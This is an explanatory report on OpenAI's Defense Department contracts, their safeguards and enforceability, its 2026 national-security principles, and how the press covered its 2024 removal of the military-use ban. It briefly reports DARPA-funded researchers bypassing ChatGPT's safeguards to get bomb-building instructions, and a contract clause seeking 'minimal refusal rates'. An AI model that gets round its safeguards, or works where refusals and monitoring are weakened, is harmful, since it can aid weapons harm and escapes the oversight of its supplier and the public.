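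OpenAI relied on technical safeguards as well as wording. Its models would run only in the cloud, not on "edge" devices such as a drone's onboard computer, and the company would control the safety software, including classifiers meant to detect forbidden uses. Cloud-only access prevents a drone from running the model after losing its connection, but a model in a data centre could still select a target that a person or another program then sends to a weapon.

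The first version barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Critics saw a loophole, partly because an agency can buy personal data from commercial brokers instead of collecting it. On 2 March, OpenAI published stronger terms that banned deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) reported the next day, citing Axios, that the parties had not yet signed the revision. The new terms still applied only to "intentional" or "deliberate" surveillance, so they may not cover information about Americans that the department gathers while watching someone else.

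OpenAI added that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, and the department's other intelligence agencies would need a separate agreement. But according to Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, the company already had a $3.5 million contract with Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch. Paul Nakasone, a member of OpenAI's board, had previously led the NSA and Cyber Command at the same time.

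Cyber Command defends American networks and attacks foreign ones, and the contract's existence doesn't show which work OpenAI supported. If it supported an attack, it would also be unclear whether the 2024 policy's ban on "unauthorized" breaches of security applied, because the policy didn't specify whether authorisation had to come from the system's owner or could come from the attacking government.

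### Whether the limits can be enforced

OpenAI said that it could verify compliance through its own software, that staff with security clearances would help oversee the work, and that it could end the contract if the department broke the terms. It also said the contract was tied to the relevant laws and policies as they stood at signing, so a later government could not widen the permitted uses by relaxing them.

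Critics doubted that the limits would hold. Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* reported concern that the limits depended on existing laws and policies. In March 2026, The Intercept objected that OpenAI had released only fragments of the contract, so the public had to trust Altman and the government. A US official quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* said that the department's contracts referred to "certain existing legal authorities" and included agreed safety mechanisms. OpenAI's defence rests mostly on those mechanisms, while the critics' argument concerns the reliance on existing legal authorities.

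The records released in September settled little. The amendment of 27 February has a "System Oversight" section, which the papers released for Google and xAI lack, but the government blacked out all of it. Another clause allows OpenAI's engineers to work at combatant commands, the headquarters that run American military operations. OpenAI counts these engineers as a safeguard, and they are well placed to notice misuse, but their job is also to help the military use the system. Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at Cambridge, thought such close collaboration cast doubt on the contractual limits.

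One dispute was over how often the models could refuse requests. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found a clause seeking "minimal refusal rates" in an updated version of the contract. A separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicated that OpenAI had accepted the updated version. A government lawyer confirmed to The Intercept that the version with the clause was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. OpenAI said the text was an early draft and that the department had removed the clause at OpenAI's request.

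Biddle noted that the lawsuit had asked only for final contracts and that none of the released papers was marked as a draft. OpenAI's explanation is still possible, since an agency can release the wrong file, but only the complete signed contract would confirm it. Either way, the department wanted a model that rarely refused, and refusals are one of the safeguards that OpenAI says protect its red lines.

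A supplier must also be able to see how its customer uses the model, because the right to end a contract is of little use if the supplier never discovers the violation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Bloomberg that he did not know whether his company's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. OpenAI has more control over its own software than a company that hands over a model, but it has acknowledged that in highly sensitive settings its "visibility may appropriately be limited".

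### The rules in late 2026

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI published principles for national security work. *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) applied the principles to OpenAI's existing Defense Department contract and described the three red lines as consistent with them.

The principles were the clearest guidance yet on the case of the intelligence summary. Uses related to targeting are "not categorically disallowed", but systems that automate much of the process, or perform a critical part of it, need "heightened scrutiny". Reviewers should consider the system's role in targeting, how close it is to the use of force, and whether people can effectively manage it. A summary that an analyst checks before anyone discusses targets would probably pass, but a ranked list of targets that officers approve in seconds should be reviewed much more strictly, because the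 principles require human judgement to be "meaningful in practice, not merely formal".

The principles on autonomous weapons are looser than the red line suggests. They rule out systems that select and attack targets without appropriate human authorisation and limits set by people. But a person need not approve each action if people have already decided matters such as the type of target, the area and the duration. A weapon that chose its own targets within those limits could therefore satisfy the principles, even though a flat ban on directing autonomous weapons would exclude it.

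The principles also allow offensive military operations, because OpenAI no longer considered the line between attack and defence workable. It had relied on that distinction for the Anduril partnership. Makanju had said in Davos that customers could not use the technology to harm people or destroy property. For approved military customers, the test was now whether people exercised enough judgement over the use of force and remained accountable for it.

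OpenAI expects decisions on particular projects to build up a body of precedent, like case law. It promised to share these precedents within the company, subject to legal and security obligations, but not with the public. OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* describes a programme, announced in August, of expertise and tools for public bodies that oversee national security work. Bodies with the legal power to demand the records could examine classified uses that journalists and researchers can't see.

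On 31 August, the Pentagon added ChatGPT to its approved tools for unclassified work after months of security tests (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). OpenAI had announced in February that it planned to offer ChatGPT on a platform that serves 3 million military and civilian staff.

A new version of the public usage policy took effect on 20 November. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access*, it required services that pass on direct access to OpenAI's models to get the company's approval. Six days later, Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described the July principles and the contract's three restrictions as current. The contract was due to end in June 2026 but can now run until June 2027.

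## How the press reported the conversation

By the time Makanju spoke in Davos, the press had been reporting for four days that OpenAI had deleted its ban on military use, and OpenAI had already told one outlet about its work with DARPA. Several later articles still presented her remarks as the first news of that work, or as the start of it.

### Before Davos

The Intercept had followed the subject for months. Its May 2023 article *Can the Pentagon Use ChatGPT?* described OpenAI's silence about a military intelligence agency's use of the chatbot. On 12 January 2024, The Intercept reported that the company had "quietly" deleted the ban in an "unannounced" change. The article opened with the deleted wording and relied on outside experts to explain what it meant. On 16 January, the outlet added another statement from OpenAI about military use, apparently the email that mentioned DARPA.

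Engadget had already reported the DARPA work. Its article *OpenAI's policy no longer explicitly bans the use of its technology* originally summarized The Intercept's report. On the morning of Sunday 14 January, Engadget added a statement from an OpenAI spokesperson, who said the company was "already working with DARPA" on tools to secure open-source software.

OpenAI gave nearly the same statement to CNBC, The Washington Times, The Register and the business technology site Verdict. The statement listed "communications surveillance" among the forbidden uses, a limit missing from Makanju's printed remarks. All four outlets were repeating the company's words, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm what it said.

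The Washington Times (2024) published its article on the day of the interview but did not mention Davos. It reported that OpenAI had rewritten its rules so that its Pentagon work could proceed. It also reported that DARPA programme manager Alvaro Velasquez had said in October 2023 that researchers he funded had bypassed ChatGPT's safeguards and made it explain how to build a bomb. The newspaper asked OpenAI whether DARPA had broken the company's rules, but the reply it printed did not answer the question.

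### Coverage of Makanju's remarks

Bloomberg led its report from Davos with the Pentagon projects and called them "a departure from the startup's earlier ban". The first version of the article did not mention DARPA or the AI Cyber Challenge, so readers could easily have taken the cybersecurity work for a new, undisclosed project. Bloomberg then updated the article to name both and to say the competition dated from the previous year.

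By the next morning, Bloomberg Law was also running the article as *OpenAI Ends Military Ban for Cybersecurity, Veteran Projects* (2024). This headline implies that OpenAI dropped the ban to make the projects possible. Makanju said only that many people had thought the ban excluded such work.

CNBC, whose article NBC San Diego republished, reused Bloomberg's main quotation from Makanju and described past protests by technology workers. Thousands of Google employees had objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that would use Google's AI to analyse drone footage. Microsoft staff had opposed a $480 million army contract for augmented-reality headsets, and more than 1,500 Amazon and Google workers had signed a letter against a $1.2 billion contract with the Israeli government and military. CNBC did not report any protest by OpenAI employees.

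By contrast, Semafor's *OpenAI is working with the Pentagon on cybersecurity projects* described the protests at Google as the peak of Silicon Valley's opposition to the Pentagon. It said that Google had since earned hundreds of millions of dollars from defence contracts, and that Russia's invasion of Ukraine and tension with China had made military work more acceptable to entrepreneurs. On this reading, OpenAI was following the rest of its industry.

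Semafor also gave a practical reason to doubt that OpenAI could separate data analysis from combat. Ukrainian forces used software that processed large amounts of data to alert artillery crews to nearby Russian targets, which let them fire much sooner. Such software makes a weapon more effective without being one itself. The example therefore supports Suchman's objection to the new policy better than a general warning about military AI would.

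Stars and Stripes, a newspaper with military readers, led with suicide among veterans. Its reporter probably used the recording, because the article described the interview as "taped" and quoted several of Makanju's sentences that do not appear in Bloomberg's text. It also included her answer about cooperation with foreign militaries, which Bloomberg, CNBC, Semafor and Futurism all left out.

The technology site Futurism was harsher. Tangermann wrote in *OpenAI Axes Ban on Military Contracts, Reveals Deal With Pentagon* that OpenAI had been "caught" removing the ban. The article contained little new reporting and took its quotations from Bloomberg, The Intercept and The Register.

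The defence trade press paid less attention to the interview. *OpenAI removes ban on military use of AI tools* (Robson, 2024) mentioned neither Makanju nor Davos. It used the spokesperson's statement and comments from Fox Walker, an analyst at GlobalData, the company behind the publication's media network. Walker expected the armed forces to use AI more widely under the new rules. He counted budgeting tools and military strategy among the uses that need not harm anyone, although a strategy may well include plans for killing.

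Airforce Technology reported that more than two dozen activists from PauseAI, a group outside OpenAI, protested at the company's headquarters on 12 February.

### Whether OpenAI dropped the ban "quietly"

The Intercept, CNBC and The Information all used the word "quietly" to describe the change, and The Information wrote that it had mostly gone unnoticed until The Intercept found it. The description is fair. In the 10 January entry of its public log of policy changes, OpenAI wrote only that it had updated the rules "to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance", without mentioning that it had removed the military clause.

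OpenAI had been more specific in November 2022, when it told customers in the same log that they no longer had to register their applications. The company could have disclosed the end of the military ban just as briefly.

OpenAI dated the log entry and published the new text, and a reporter found the deletion within two days. Futurism's word "caught" implies that OpenAI tried to hide the change, which the log doesn't establish. Makanju's explanation that the deletion was part of a broader update is consistent with the log, though a broad rewrite also makes a single deletion harder to notice.

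### Whether Davos revealed the Pentagon work

OpenAI's part in the AI Cyber Challenge had been public for five months. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Launches Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge to Protect America’s Critical Software* (9 August 2023) named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft as DARPA's partners. The government announced the almost $20 million prize competition at Black Hat, a large hacking conference in Las Vegas.

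The new information from Makanju was the talks about veteran suicide and her answer on foreign militaries. She also repeated, as a named senior executive, an explanation that had previously come from spokespeople. Futurism's headline that OpenAI "Reveals Deal With Pentagon" therefore misleadingly presented the DARPA work as new. "Deal" also suggests a contract, which neither Makanju's printed remarks nor the spokesperson's statement mentioned.

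Later coverage repeated the mistake about timing. Fortune's *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (October 2024) dated the first reports of Pentagon work to a week after the deletion. Engadget had published OpenAI's statement four days after the deletion, and the White House had announced the DARPA partnership long before either date.

### Whether the work began after the ban

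The August 2023 announcement came before the policy change, but CNBC wrote that the change came "as OpenAI begins to work" with the Defense Department. That wording makes the deletion look like the step that allowed the work to begin.

The announcement doesn't show how much OpenAI had done by January, however. The White House had scheduled the first qualifying event for spring 2024, so the competitors still had most of their work to do. CNBC's phrase would be defensible if it meant practical work was just starting. But the spokesperson had said OpenAI was "already working" with DARPA, and Makanju used a similar tense in Davos.

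The Washington Times described the order of events more accurately when it wrote that OpenAI changed its rules to let existing work proceed. Bloomberg's word "departure" also reasonably describes the change in the written policy. Bloomberg's updated article and Stars and Stripes both gave the competition's earlier date, but neither pointed out that the ban was in force then.

### How talks about veteran suicide became a project

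Makanju described an idea that OpenAI was exploring. Other outlets retold her remark with different accounts of how far along the work was and which government partner was involved.

| Source | Description of the work | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| Makanju, quoted by Stars and Stripes | "exploring whether it can assist" | Not specified in the quotation |
| Bloomberg | "initial talks" | US government |
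| Semafor | Discussions about "developing tools" | US government |
| Stars and Stripes, in its own words | "teamed up" to explore uses | Defense Department |
| Ben's Bites | "working with" the partner on prevention | US military |

Three days after the interview, DailyAI's *OpenAI says its AI can now be used in military applications* (2024) listed suicide prevention among several Defense Department projects that OpenAI "is working on", a claim as strong as the one in Ben's Bites. Neither publication offered evidence that the talks had progressed.

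The retellings probably named the Defense Department as OpenAI's partner on the veterans work because of the order of Makanju's sentences. In the Stars and Stripes quotations, her remark about veterans comes right after one about cybersecurity work with the department, so a listener could easily assume that it was involved in both. Bloomberg's wording could instead refer to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The retellings described a tentative discussion with an unnamed part of the government as active work for the military, which made OpenAI's relationship with the Pentagon look broader than Makanju's words did.

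### Energy and human-level AI

Reporters also used the interview for stories unrelated to the Pentagon. Reuters' *OpenAI CEO Altman says at Davos future AI depends on energy breakthrough* (2024) led with Altman's view that AI would consume far more power than people expected. "There's no way to get there without a breakthrough," he said. He favoured nuclear fusion, or cheaper solar power with storage, and also wished the world would embrace nuclear fission. Reuters noted that in 2021 he had personally invested $375 million in Helion Energy, a fusion company that later agreed to supply Microsoft.

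Bloomberg's own energy article put more weight on uncertainty. Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says We Still Don’t Know How Much Energy AI Will Need* (2024) quoted Sam Altman as saying that demand for energy would force more investment in technologies that do not burn carbon. That prediction was hopeful, because a company that needs electricity quickly can also buy it from a gas power station.

CNBC focused on Sam Altman's remarks about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do tasks about as well as people. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman says human-level AI is coming*, which reproduced the story, Altman said AGI would "change the world much less than we all think" and would change jobs less too. CNBC Africa's *Tech execs say a type of AI that can outdo humans* repeated the remark and added his estimate that AGI could arrive in the "reasonably close-ish future".

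VentureBeat compared Altman's remarks in Davos with what he had written in February 2023. He had warned then that a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals "could cause grievous harm to the world", and had predicted that powerful AI would greatly speed up progress. The warning is compatible with his Davos remarks because it concerned a worst case and a more capable kind of system. The prediction is harder to reconcile with his claim that the world will change less than people think. VentureBeat noted that Davos focused on economics rather than futuristic ideas, and that most of the board members who had dismissed Altman were gone. Either fact might explain his milder tone, but neither shows that he had changed his mind.

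Quartz also misreported the remarks on energy and elections. It wrote that Microsoft owned Helion, though Reuters had described Microsoft only as a future customer. It also cited Altman's line that America would "be fine" as evidence that he wasn't particularly worried about AI's effect on voters. In Stone and Ward's article, which TechCentral carried, the line was about the effect of politics on AI, and Altman was openly uneasy about the misuse of AI in elections.

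### Altman's share of the coverage and Makanju's

Altman dominated the coverage of every subject except the military. Stone and Ward's elections article quotes about 76 words from him and 19 from Makanju, although she had worked on elections at Facebook. Reuters' energy article doesn't mention her. Ben's Bites, which tried to summarise the whole conversation, attributed most of its statements to Altman and "a few" to her.

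Bloomberg's military article instead quotes Makanju more than Altman. It quotes one 39-word sentence from her, about a "blanket prohibition", and 16 words from him, all about elections. CNBC and Futurism reprinted her sentence in full, so many readers knew her position only from that sentence. In it, she explained why OpenAI removed the old rule but not how the company would judge new military work.

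### How coverage in 2026 recalled the change

Some reporting on OpenAI's classified-network agreement referred back to the events of January 2024. In *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban*, published in March 2026, Gizmodo wrote that OpenAI had "quietly" updated its policy and credited The Intercept with discovering the change. Gizmodo argued that the deletion had "paved the way" for OpenAI's own Pentagon contract and the later dispute over classified systems.

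Deleting the published ban on "military and warfare" removed an obvious conflict with a contract for "warfighting". But Gizmodo's main news, taken from Wired, was the Pentagon's earlier use of OpenAI's models through Microsoft. That use weakens the claim that the ban had been a serious barrier.

Biddle's September 2026 article on the "minimal refusal rates" clause did not mention the deletion, even though his outlet, The Intercept, had first reported it. He began his account of the military agreements with the 2025 contracts. His article disclosed that The Intercept had sued OpenAI in 2024 over the use of copyrighted articles to train ChatGPT. Neither Biddle nor Gizmodo mentioned Makanju or the Davos interview.
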